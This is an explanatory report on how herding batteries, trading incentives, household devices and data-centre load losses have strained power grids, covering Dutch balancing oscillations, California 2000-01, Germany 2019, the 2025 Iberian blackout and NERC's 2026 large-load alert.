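Overshoots become more frequent when companies react late, because each overshoot then costs them less. The grid was short of power for most of the 15-minute period, and that shortage still affects the price when the surplus appears near the end. For fast batteries, the loss from a joint reaction shrinks from 0.44 to 0.13, while the gain from reacting alone barely changes. Slower ramps also reduce the loss, so they make overshoots slightly more common. But they spread each overshoot over several minutes, which gives the reserves time to adjust. Lips and Lens therefore consider a ramp limit good for stability on balance.

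They are more critical of the longer data delay. TenneT wanted to make profits from reacting less certain, but the delay may push decisions later into the period, when the game makes overshoots more likely. The modest improvement after December 2024 suggests that the delay may have discouraged some companies from reacting, but doesn't prove it, because TenneT was also changing its reserves and controller.

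Real companies don't usually solve for equilibria, so Lips and Lens also simulated players that learn from experience. Each player gradually favoured the choice that had paid off, or would have paid off, in earlier rounds. When players always took the option with the best record, they overshot in fewer than 1% of games on average. When they kept some randomness in their choices, the average was between 14% and 26%, depending on the timing, the ramp and the price rules. In a few settings, they overshot more than half the time. Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing, but their results support a narrower claim, that overshoots persist while companies keep varying their choices. They expect both people and machine-learning programs to vary their choices in this way, but they didn't test any program in commercial use.

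Having only two players also exaggerates the role of chance. If a hundred 3-megawatt batteries each had an independent 60% chance of joining, their total would nearly always fall between 150 and 210 megawatts, close to the 200 needed, because independent choices average out in a large group. The choices would not average out this way if the batteries tended to act together.

### A herd of batteries in Belgium

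*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulated batteries that all followed the same kind of rule on the Belgian grid, using the country's minute-by-minute imbalances for 2023. A battery discharged at full power when the published price was above an upper threshold, charged at full power when it was below a lower one, and otherwise stayed idle. The thresholds depended on how much risk the owner would accept. In each simulated minute, the operator activated the cheapest suitable reserves and calculated a price, which reached the batteries after a delay. Their response then changed the imbalance the operator had to correct.

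With 200 megawatts of batteries, balancing costs were about 12.5% lower than with none. Costs rose again as more batteries joined, and from 450 megawatts upward they were higher than with none. The increase came entirely from overshoots, which the operator had to correct with reserves. The 450 megawatts come on top of whatever was already reacting to prices in 2023, so the figure is not a safe limit for Belgium's total battery capacity.

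The battery owners had little reason to stop, because they were still making money when their batteries' combined behavior had become a burden. Their profit per megawatt fell steeply as the first batteries joined and then more slowly. Settlement payments recovered only part of the cost of the overshoots, and the operator paid the rest.

Averaging over the 15-minute settlement period also hides much of the imbalance. If the grid is 400 megawatts short for half the period and has a surplus of 400 megawatts for the other half, its average imbalance is zero, even though the operator had to activate reserves in both directions. In the simulation, imbalances measured each minute grew clearly worse as batteries joined, while the 15-minute averages hardly changed. Anyone who monitors a grid using only settlement data could therefore miss the oscillations completely.

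Dutch price rules deal with part of this problem. When the need for reserves swings back and forth within a period, TenneT applies two prices, and a company that deviates in either direction gets the worse one. In the game, Lips and Lens found fewer overshoots under the Dutch rules than under the German ones. But on extreme days, according to Netbeheer Nederland's figures, two prices applied in 75% of periods, so the threat of a bad price did not prevent the swings.

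Bruninx and colleagues compared Belgium's current price formula with two proposed by its system operator, Elia. With 300 megawatts or more of batteries, balancing costs were lowest under one of the proposed formulas, which averages the cost of different reserves. It produced fewer extreme prices and so triggered fewer reactions. With few batteries, the current formula worked better because its price signal is stronger. The overall pattern was the same under all three formulas.

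The simple controllers in this simulation fail as a group because none of them considers its own effect on the price or what the others will do. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators should reward controllers that do, so more capable AI could calm the oscillations. Engineers have already designed battery controllers that use reinforcement learning, but most of that work aims to raise one company's profit, so it can't show how a market full of such controllers would behave. The Belgian model also leaves out the sharing of reserves between countries, and it recalculates reserves every minute, while the real operator does so every four seconds.

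### What the rules can change

The Dutch regulator, ACM, has since changed how much reserve power TenneT must hold. Under its *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 22 januari 2026* (2026), in force since March 2026, TenneT bases its needs on daily forecasts of equipment failures and of errors in predicted wind and solar output, whereas it previously made a full analysis only every six months. The minimum amount of automatic reserves depends on the gap between one-minute and 15-minute imbalances, and must cover all but the most extreme 0.5% in each direction. TenneT must therefore hold more automatic reserves when swings widen, even if the averages are steady. The extra reserves protect the grid, but the incentive that caused the battery swings remains.

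Limits on how fast storage facilities can change their output have been harder to keep in place. In a separate case, ACM had required facilities of between 1 and 50 megawatts to adjust their output by at least 1% and at most 20% per minute. It dropped the requirement after Energie-Nederland objected that the rule was unnecessary and made the energy transition needlessly expensive.

TenneT currently publishes companies' asking prices for balancing energy one day in advance, and companies can revise their bids until 25 minutes before the period starts. In September 2026 ACM's draft decision *Wijziging publicatietijdstip biedprijsladders balanceringsenergie* (2026) proposed delaying publication until the bids are final, from April 2027. A company that sees a large gap between its own bid and the next one knows how far it can raise its price without losing its place. Repeated bidding also lets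 companies signal to each other, follow each other's prices and notice at once when a rival undercuts them. ACM considers this a growing risk as algorithmic trading spreads, and says it has already seen bidding that does not fit the market's design.

Tacit collusion of this kind affects the equipment only if the bids also change how much power is available or when it flows. In Australia, staff of the national energy market commission have warned that automatic bidding software could collude and could also push the power system to its limits.

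Since 2024, the EU's regulation against energy market abuse, REMIT, has also required companies that trade by algorithm to keep risk controls on their systems and to notify their regulators. These controls can catch a program that sends absurd orders, but they are less suited to oscillations like the Dutch ones, where each battery can stay within its owner's limits and the excess appears only in the total. A ramp limit also affects the total, but as the Dutch associations pointed out, the total still grows with every battery that connects.

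### Marks on the continental frequency

Trading can disturb the grid's frequency even without AI or programs that react to published data. Contracts start and end at fixed times, so power stations change output together while consumption changes gradually. The *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, lists power stations that start and stop at the change of the hour among the causes of frequency deviations. The physicist Benjamin Schäfer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the effects of trading intervals are visible in recordings of grid frequency.

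The continental grid's frequency should normally stay within 0.05 hertz of 50 hertz. In 2025 it was outside that range for 13,922 minutes, or 2.6% of the year, against a permitted maximum of 15,000. The total was about 11,000 minutes in both 2021 and 2022, and around 15,000 in both 2023 and 2024. The operators missed the target in 2023 mainly because of long periods of high frequency, to which Bulgaria and France contributed most. The Dutch oscillations were therefore only one of several influences, and we can't tell from the continental total whether TenneT's measures caused any of the improvement in 2025.

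Leaving this narrow range doesn't by itself endanger the power supply. The fastest reserves on the continental grid are sized for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, so a 1-gigawatt swing alone is unlikely to cause a blackout. But Netbeheer Nederland warned that in extreme cases the oscillations could put the grid into an emergency state with far-reaching consequences. The danger is greatest when the reserves are already in use, as they were in Germany in June 2019.

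## Have market incentives ever helped to strain or black out a grid?

The Dutch oscillations did not cut off anyone's power. Three other episodes came closer to a blackout or ended in one: California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, a run of shortages in Germany in June 2019, and the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025. Market incentives mattered most in California and, on the published evidence, least in Iberia. No investigation has reported that AI was involved in any of the three.

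### California, 2000–01

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. The big utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations and bought electricity daily on an exchange, while the state limited the rates most of their customers paid. Supply then tightened across the western United States. Companies had built few new plants, a dry year cut hydropower from the Pacific Northwest, and natural gas became expensive. By December 2000, the exchange price was more than ten times its level a year earlier.

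Scarcity explains only part of that rise. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated in 2002 what prices would have been in a fully competitive market, given the cost of fuel and the plants available. They attributed 59% of the increase in spending between the summers of 1999 and 2000 to market power, which is a seller's ability to raise the price by offering less. A company with five identical plants earns more revenue by shutting one if that raises the price by more than a quarter, and it also saves fuel. Reliant Energy shut down most of its Californian capacity for two days in June 2000 to push prices up, and later paid $13.8 million to settle with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

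The trading company Enron became notorious for other strategies, whose effects on the grid varied widely. Its lawyers described them in memos that FERC published in 2002. In "Death Star", Enron collected payments for relieving congested power lines by scheduling electricity around a loop, which did not reduce the congestion. "Get Shorty" was more dangerous, because Enron sold the system operator reserves that it did not have and planned to buy them back at a lower price before anyone needed them. In "Fat Boy", Enron exaggerated its customers' demand so that surplus power would reach the real-time market, where it fetched a better price. This deceived the operator, but the extra power was real and arrived when the grid was short.

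The utilities had their own reason to distort the schedules. They could hold down the exchange price by declaring less demand than they expected, which left the system operator, CAISO, to find thousands of megawatts at the last minute.

CAISO ordered rolling blackouts on six days between January and May 2001, in which operators disconnected one district after another to keep enough reserves for the rest. Demand during the January blackouts was roughly a third below the summer peak, but plants with more than 10,000 megawatts of capacity were out of service. Some had broken down after running hard all summer. A bottleneck on the lines between southern and northern California also kept power from reaching the north, where the January blackouts occurred.

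Investigators disagreed about how many of the outages were genuine. An early FERC audit found no sign that owners had invented them. The California Public Utilities Commission concluded in 2002 that five generating companies could have prevented most of the blackouts by running the capacity they had, which the companies denied. A recorded telephone call provides direct evidence of at least one false outage. In it, an Enron trader asked a Las Vegas plant to find a reason to shut down on 17 January 2001, a day of blackouts. The plant produced only about 50 megawatts, too little to have caused the blackouts alone.

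High prices also reduced supply over several months through ordinary business decisions. The utilities were paying far more for electricity than they could charge, and they stopped paying many of the small generators that supplied them. By the blackouts of 19 and 20 March 2001, small generators with roughly 3,000 megawatts of capacity were off, largely because the utilities had not paid them.

FERC's staff concluded in 2003 that a supply shortage and a badly flawed market design were the root causes of California's electricity crisis, and that market manipulation had made it worse. People devised the manipulation strategies and carried them out, often by telephone. A program told to maximise profit under the same rules could have found some of these strategies, but there is no evidence in the Californian record that one did.

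### Germany, June 2019

On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, much less electricity flowed into the German grid than companies had scheduled. The shortfall peaked at about 6 gigawatts, around twice the reserves that the four system operators had under contract. The operators covered the rest with help from neighbouring countries, emergency purchases on the exchange and cuts to industrial customers that had agreed to be interrupted, and no other customers lost power.

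Poor forecasts of wind and solar output explain some of the gap. The price rules also made it profitable to be short of power. A change to the reserve auctions in October 2018 had lowered what the operators paid for reserves, and with it the imbalance price. When power was scarce, the exchange price shortly before delivery could therefore rise above the imbalance price.

Suppose a trader with no plant sells 100 megawatts for a quarter of an hour at €150 per megawatt-hour, then settles the shortfall at €80. The trader makes €1,750 on 25 megawatt-hours it never supplied. The buyer believes it has covered its customers' needs and leaves its own gas turbine off. The sale hides part of the shortage until delivery, when the operators have to fill it from reserves.

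The German rules thus rewarded deviations that made the shortage worse, the opposite of passive balancing, and the reward did not shrink fast enough as more sellers joined. German law already required companies to keep their schedules balanced, but the operators could see only the total shortage in real time and had to work out afterwards which companies were short.

The federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, examined the companies' positions and trading records and found that several had failed to keep their accounts balanced. It later fined two trading companies a total of a few hundred thousand euros for offering power they did not have. In 2020 it tied the imbalance price more closely to the last trades before delivery and added a margin, so that a company short of power would normally pay more than the market price. Programs already placed many of the orders on Germany's short-term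 market in 2019, but the cases concerned the companies' conduct, regardless of whether a person or a program had entered the orders.

### Voltage and reactive power

The Iberian blackout began with a voltage problem. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends heavily on reactive power. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors twice in every cycle, and on average does no useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that coils "consume" reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors "produce" it, which raises the voltage. A power line behaves like a coil when it carries a lot of current and like a capacitor when it carries little, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances,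 so operators have to correct the voltage close to where it is wrong.

Conventional power stations and the inverters in solar and wind farms can all adjust their reactive power continuously. In Portugal, plants above 1 megawatt do so. Spanish rules instead had most renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to the electricity a plant delivers, whatever the voltage. According to EPRI (2025), Spain had for many years required these plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability.

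*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) shows what happens when plants that absorb reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 reduce their output. For each megawatt they deliver, these plants absorb tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2, megavars of reactive power. If they deliver 500 megawatts less, they therefore also absorb about 100 megavars less. The voltage rises at once, even though no part of the grid has failed.

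### The last half hour in Iberia

A panel of 49 experts from system operators and regulators prepared the final report on the blackout, which ENTSO-E published in March 2026. Solar and wind made up about 70% of Spain's generation that day. Only ten conventional stations were available to control voltage, few of them in the south-west, where most of the renewable plants were. One station had dropped out and its replacement was not connected in time.

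Shortly after noon the power flows began to oscillate. According to Bialek, the first episode, at 12:03, came from the controls of a single renewable plant. In the second, at 12:19, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern engineers already knew. The operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that hold the voltage down. The oscillations stopped, but each line now carried less current, and the voltage rose.

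At 12:32:00 the grid's voltage was still within limits. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the same minute, 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants cut back or disconnected for unknown reasons, and that local networks drew 317 megawatts more, partly because rooftop solar systems were switching off.

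The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. These plants had also been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so the voltage jumped again when they disconnected. ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists the next two losses as 727 megawatts near Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. The grid had lost 2 gigawatts in about 20 seconds, and every disconnection raised the voltage at the remaining plants.

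By 12:33:19 the grids of Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later protective devices opened the alternating-current lines to France, which kept the disturbance from spreading north. Automatic load shedding disconnected customers as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Here it reduced the load on the lines further, which worsened the overvoltage, although Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

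Several defences against high voltage were too slow or too weak. People had to switch Spain's shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. About half of France's reactors can connect automatically. According to Albustami and Taha, the final report found that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Some conventional stations absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power the operator had requested, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this. The owners of some renewable plants had set overvoltage relays to trip below the required voltage, so the plants disconnected while the transmission grid was still under its limit of 435 kilovolts.

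Much of this fits the pattern of an emergent failure. Plants at a fixed power factor were following the rules, and a relay that disconnects a plant at high voltage protects its equipment, but together they drove the voltage up. The fit is imperfect because some relays had the wrong settings and some power stations did not fully meet their obligations. In the last minute, conventional relays and inverter controls determined the outcome faster than any person could have intervened.

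### What part did prices play?

ENTSO-E's final report on the Iberian blackout lists rapid reductions in output among many interacting causes, and prices are one possible reason for them. When the price falls below zero, a solar plant without a subsidy pays to deliver electricity, and its owner can order the inverters to cut output within seconds. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) paraphrases the report as saying that rapid variations by power plants, storage or consumers, "for example, a rapid reduction in PV injection following negative prices", can abruptly change the flows on the transmission grid. These variations add stress to the system and can contribute to larger imbalances and the activation of defence plans, particularly when the power factor is fixed.

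That passage describes what such changes can do, using negative prices as an example, but it does not attribute the fall at 12:32 to them. Enlit, Power Magazine and ENTSO-E's presentation give no figure for how many of the 500 megawatts were a response to prices. Power Magazine mentions schedule changes, market signals and protection trips as alternative reasons for a drop in output.

The published numbers give a rough upper limit on how much prices contributed. If prices had caused the entire 500-megawatt reduction, they would account for about a fifth of the more than 2.5 gigawatts lost in the 78 seconds before the final collapse. They would also account for about 100 megavars of lost absorption, less than was lost with the Granada transformer alone. These amounts are an imperfect guide to the effect of prices, though, because in a cascade an early reduction can trigger much larger losses.

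The link between trading and voltage is clearer earlier that morning. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, reported in *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de Abril* (2025) that from ten o'clock voltage variations coincided with changes of schedule or adjustments of balancing energy. ENTSO-E found that plants without ramp limits sometimes changed their output so fast that the effect resembled switching a piece of grid equipment. In its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), EPRI lists "market-driven dispatch patterns" among the conditions behind the blackout and notes that schedule changes at the top of the hour had contributed to earlier oscillations. Two large generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review.

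Responsibility is disputed, so each side has a reason to stress some causes over others. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, CNMC, opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the big power companies. Red Eléctrica denies that it failed. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) suggests that the market may have played a less direct role, in that years of work on joining Europe's electricity markets may have drawn attention away from the physical operation of the grid.

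Weak voltage control explains the blackout better than prices do. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Portugal faced similar conditions but had no voltage trouble until the Spanish collapse spread to its grid. The best-documented incentive problem in Spain was the lack of a penalty for power stations that failed to absorb the required reactive power.

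The panel's recommendations included smoothing rapid changes in output, through stricter connection requirements or controller settings, and moving renewable plants from a fixed power factor to voltage control. Spain began authorising renewable plants to provide voltage control in October 2025. A plant under voltage control can still cut its output when the price turns negative, but its reactive power then responds to the voltage and no longer falls automatically with output. To find out what happened at 12:32, investigators would need to match each large plant's output with the instruction its inverters received and the reason for it, whether a price, a new schedule or a fault.

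## Can cars, home batteries and data centres acting at once destabilise a grid?

Household devices are much smaller than the traders' batteries that overshot on the Dutch grid, but there are far more of them. An electric car, a home battery or a water heater can do its work at almost any hour of the night, so its owner can let a program choose the cheapest hour. This usually helps the grid, because power tends to be cheap when it is plentiful, but it can cause problems when a low price reaches everyone at the same moment. Data centres can act together even without a price signal. In July 2026, data centres drawing thousands of megawatts disconnected from the Virginia grid after a single line failed.

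### Reacting to the last price

Suppose a system operator sets a new retail price every five minutes. It knows what suppliers charge but not how customers will respond, so it expects customers to use as much as in the last interval and sets the price at which suppliers will produce that amount. Demand rises 100 megawatts above the level at which the market would settle, and the operator raises the price enough to bring in another 100 megawatts of supply. If customers respond 1.2 times as strongly as suppliers, the higher price cuts demand to 120 megawatts below the settled level. The operator then lowers the price, and demand climbs to 144 megawatts above the settled level.

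If *r* is the ratio of the two responses, the deviation after *n* intervals is (−*r*)ⁿ times the original one.

| Intervals elapsed | Deviation if *r* = 0.8 (MW) | Deviation if *r* = 1.2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 1 | −80 | −120 |
| 2 | +64 | +144 |
| 5 | −33 | −249 |
| 10 | +11 | +619 |

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) proved a general version of this result in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*. Their condition depends on elasticity, the percentage by which consumption or production changes when the price changes by 1%. They define *θ* as the largest value, across all prices, of the consumers' elasticity divided by the producers'. If *θ* is below 1, the market settles after a disturbance.

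Prices and demand can become volatile well before that limit. When small random shocks keep disturbing demand, the average fluctuation in supply from one interval to the next can be as large as *C*/(1 − *θ*), where *C* depends on the size of the shocks. This ceiling is 2*C* when *θ* is 0.5 and 10*C* when *θ* is 0.9.

A ratio above 1 doesn't always mean instability. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary ratio reaches 2 but the market is stable because some of the demand ignores the price. For the same reason, Roozbehani and colleagues expect little harm if only a small share of customers pay real-time prices. Better forecasting by the operator helps only partly. In their simulation of an operator that predicted demand from several past intervals, the market recovered from small disturbances at ratios up to about 3, but above 1.05 it failed to recover from some starting points.

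The model can't show a blackout, because it assumes unlimited generating capacity, uncongested lines and enough reserves at all times. It also assumes that customers never tell the operator in advance how much they would buy at each price, so the operator has to guess.

Demand can also bunch without any feedback. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million consumers, each with a maximum price it would pay. A consumer bought one unit of electricity whenever the market price was at or below that limit, then lowered the limit because it needed less. At each step when it didn't buy, it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising the limit, to represent a growing need. Many consumers ended up waiting for a slightly lower price, and an unusually low one made them all buy at once. Average demand was 979 units per step, but the peaks were more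 than 100 times as high. Prices more than three standard deviations below the average occurred only 0.14% of the time, but 16% of all consumption took place at those prices.

Prices in this simulation did not respond to demand. In a real market, a rush of buyers would raise the price and deter some of them, although a price that responded late could start the oscillation shown in the table. Real devices also limit peaks more tightly than the simulation did. A car driven 7,500 miles a year needs about 2,100 kilowatt-hours, which a 7-kilowatt home charger delivers in about 300 hours, or 3.4% of the year. Even if every car charged at once, their combined demand would be about 29 times its average.

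Neither model contains AI. Their results depend only on how strongly consumers respond and how closely their responses coincide, regardless of whether a person, a timer or a trained program makes the choice.

### Cheap hours

Fixed night tariffs produce a milder kind of bunching. In Britain, storage heaters on the Economy 7 tariff have pushed up demand after midnight for decades. Many Finnish water heaters start at ten in the evening, when night rates begin. The EV Project, a US study that recorded charging in the early 2010s, found that demand from electric cars in San Diego shot up at midnight, when the cheapest rate started, and ordinary timers were enough to cause the jump.

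British rules require the grid to survive the sudden loss of 1,800 megawatts of supply. Switching on about 257,000 home car chargers of 7 kilowatts each at once would upset the balance between supply and demand by the same amount. Britain has well over a million electric cars. About 180,000 home batteries would have the same effect if they all switched at once from discharging at 5 kilowatts to charging at 5 kilowatts.

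In August 2019, a lightning strike in England caused a wind farm, part of a gas plant and many small generators to stop supplying the grid. The grid lost about 1,900 megawatts within two minutes, more than that day's reserves could cover, and automatic relays cut off about a million customers. The event involved no AI, and the disturbance came from generators rather than demand.

Operators can handle a larger jump if they expect it. When England's World Cup semi-final against West Germany ended in July 1990, British demand rose by about 2,800 megawatts as viewers switched on kettles and lights. The operator had prepared for the surge, which took minutes to build. A jump caused by a tariff that starts at the same time every night is at least as easy to predict. Programs that follow a changing price are harder to plan for, because the operator has to forecast both the price and the response.

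In a planned test in July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of 535 megawatts for two hours in the evening. The organisers had arranged the time in advance, and the extra power arrived when the grid could use it.

Trials of electric-car charging suggest that central scheduling spreads demand better than a tariff alone. In a field experiment in Alberta, Canada, the economists Megan Bailey, David Brown and colleagues found that cheaper off-peak rates moved charging out of the evening but made cars more likely to charge at the same time, which could overload local transformers. When a central system scheduled the cars instead, it could stagger their charging. In Electric Nation, a British trial with nearly 700 drivers, most accepted having their charging slowed at busy times.

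Central scheduling also carries a risk, because it gives one company control over a large block of demand. Octopus Energy says the devices it manages have a capacity of more than a gigawatt. If a faulty update made 257,000 chargers start together, demand would jump as much as if their owners had all responded to the same price. The number of megawatts one company's software can switch therefore matters as much as the number of cars on the road.

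### Delays, staggered hours and licences

To keep chargers from all switching at once, Britain has required new home and workplace chargers since June 2022 to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change their power. Companies can remotely extend the maximum to 30 minutes, and drivers can override the delay. If 257,000 chargers respond to the same low price, a ten-minute spread turns an instant jump in demand of 1,800 megawatts into a rise of about 180 megawatts a minute. For the group as a whole, that is half the maximum ramp rate that Dutch grid operators proposed for units that react to their balancing data.

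The delay slows the rise in demand but doesn't reduce it. Ten minutes later all the cars are charging, and they still overload a local transformer that can't carry them. The delay also has little effect on an oscillation whose swings last half an hour. It works best against sudden jumps, which leave the reserves no time to respond.

Staggered tariffs also reduce the peak, because different households get different cheap hours. In France, the network company Enedis assigns off-peak periods locally, so millions of water heaters don't all start together. But this works only while customers follow the assigned hours. If they all switch to a tariff that tracks the national wholesale price, they receive the same signal again.

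The British government also plans to license companies that control household devices remotely. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 covers companies able to control 300 megawatts or more, a sixth of the largest loss the grid has to survive. A threshold for each company would still leave a gap if ten companies, each controlling 200 megawatts, set their devices to charge in the same half-hour of cheap electricity.

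Security researchers have simulated the worst case, in which an intruder takes over large numbers of high-power household devices and switches them on or off at the same time. Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University found in 2018 that changing a small share of total demand could disturb the grid's frequency or overload lines, and in some models start a cascade of failures. Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 with a larger model that included more of the protective equipment used on real grids. In most of their simulations, automatic load shedding and other protections contained the damage. Some customers lost power, but a system-wide blackout was hard to cause.

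Both studies concern deliberate attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how likely legitimate programs are to act together. They do show what would happen if such programs did, since the grid responds to the change in power whatever the motive. The more reassuring result depends on protection that suits the disturbance. In the Iberian blackout, load shedding worked as designed but made the overvoltage worse.

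### Data centres that leave the grid together

Computing at a large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid. Servers can't tolerate even a brief loss of voltage, so every site has batteries or flywheels that take over instantly, and usually diesel generators as further backup. When a site switches to this equipment, the grid can lose the whole load in a fraction of a second. The immediate danger is then too much power on the grid, which raises both frequency and voltage.

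The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada, reconstructed one such loss in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Protective relays correctly cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. Automatic equipment at both ends of the line then tried three times to reconnect it, but the fault was permanent. Nearby customers received six sharp voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

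Many data centres can run on batteries during a dip and return to the grid straight afterwards. But some also count the dips, and when they reach a limit, typically three in one minute, they switch to backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. That evening, when the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

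The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres. Lauby (2025) told federal regulators in *NERC Activities and Plans to Address Reliability Impacts from Large Load Integration* that the loss came from 60 connection points at 25 substations. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, a small deviation on a grid that covers most of eastern North America. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring it down.

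A similar loss followed in February 2025. Lauby, NERC's chief engineer, put it at 1,800 megawatts, while PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, puts it at about 1,500.

The largest loss so far came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. The voltage rose as they left, which set off a second wave of 1,099 megawatts. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of nearly 4%. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss at roughly 3,000 megawatts, which is close to the first wave alone. PJM told power stations to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant harm to reliability.

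The second wave resembles the Iberian cascade, but in Virginia the process stopped after one more round. Conventional protective equipment did the switching, and nothing in the published account suggests that AI controlled it. Some of the servers the equipment protected may have been training or running AI models.

A loss of 3.8 gigawatts of demand would be more serious on a smaller grid. It exceeds the 3-gigawatt loss for which continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves. On a 50-hertz grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, it would initially raise the frequency by about 0.6 hertz per second. ERCOT, which operates Texas's separate grid, has calculated that suddenly losing about 2.6 gigawatts of demand could push the frequency close to the level at which power stations start to disconnect. ERCOT's slides from a conference that NERC (2026) held in February list about 5.7 gigawatts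 of large loads already operating and about 17.2 gigawatts more at some stage of approval.

### Shared signals and shared settings

Cars that all start charging at midnight are herding, because their owners or programs follow the same price. If enough of them respond, the price changes, which affects the next decision. In July 2024, data centres also disconnected at the same time, after the third voltage dip, because each site measured the voltage at its own connection and applied a limit that many others also used. They were not responding to a market signal or to each other.

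Many Bitcoin miners in Texas shut down when electricity becomes too expensive relative to the value of the coins they produce, which usually helps the grid. The same machines also drop out after faults on the grid, when equipment automatically disconnects them to protect the computers from bad voltage. Lauby counted 25 such losses between November 2023 and January 2025, each of 100 to 400 megawatts.

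The difference affects which safeguards work. An operator can reduce herding by changing the price formula, publishing better data or adding a random delay. A delay of several minutes would not work for protective equipment, which has to act within milliseconds to save the servers. The remedy there is to make each site ride through short disturbances, either by staying connected or by reconnecting as soon as the voltage recovers. Owners could also vary how many voltage dips each site tolerates before disconnecting, so that no single sequence of faults removes every site at once.

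The effects of shared settings should be easier to predict than herding, because an engineer who knows the settings can calculate which sites will disconnect after a given fault. But grid planners did not have this information. NERC (2026) acknowledged in the background to a later alert that planning studies had not predicted the losses.

Data centres could also start to move their work at the same time. Google already shifts some computing tasks to other times or places to use cleaner electricity, and has agreed with US utilities to reduce AI work when their grids are short of power. If many companies let software move work to the cheapest region, a price difference could shift hundreds of megawatts from one grid to another. More load could then collect in places where the sites have similar protection, so more of it could disconnect at once.

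### Power swings in AI training

AI training can also disturb the grid while a data centre stays connected. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which calculate briefly and then exchange results before any of them can continue. Power use is high during the calculation and falls during the exchange. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that tens of thousands of chips could raise or lower their power use together, changing a data centre's demand almost instantly by tens of megawatts.

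The timing of these swings matters as well as their size. In every large grid, groups of generators swing against each other at natural rhythms, as those in Iberia and eastern Europe did before the 2025 blackout. A load that rises and falls at the same rhythm adds a little energy each cycle and can build up a much larger oscillation. Faster swings in load can twist the shafts of nearby generators. Dozens of scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in a 2025 paper that AI power swings can "cause physical damage" to grid infrastructure, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

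Of all the cases in which demand moves together, AI training runs involve AI most directly. One company starts the run, and its software deliberately keeps the chips in step, so the resulting swings in demand aren't an emergent failure among independent agents. Having one company in control also makes the problem easier to fix. The company can give the chips filler work during pauses, limit how fast their power use changes, or put batteries between the computers and the grid. Filler work wastes electricity and batteries cost money, so a company has little reason to pay for either unless the grid operator requires it.

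### Rules for large loads

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains the alert by citing sudden load reductions and significant oscillations that happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

NERC's alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions". Grid companies should collect each data centre's protection settings and expected ramp rates, and work out which faults could take several sites off the grid at once. Where possible, they should test a new site by varying the voltage 10% above and below normal while its computers are running. They should also install fast recorders, and study a site again if its owner converts it from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

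These actions are recommendations, so NERC can't penalise grid companies for failing to carry them out, although the companies had to report their progress by 3 August. NERC sent the alert to the companies that plan and run the grid because data-centre owners were not yet subject to its standards. A grid operator could therefore follow all the advice and still depend on its data-centre customers to change their equipment.

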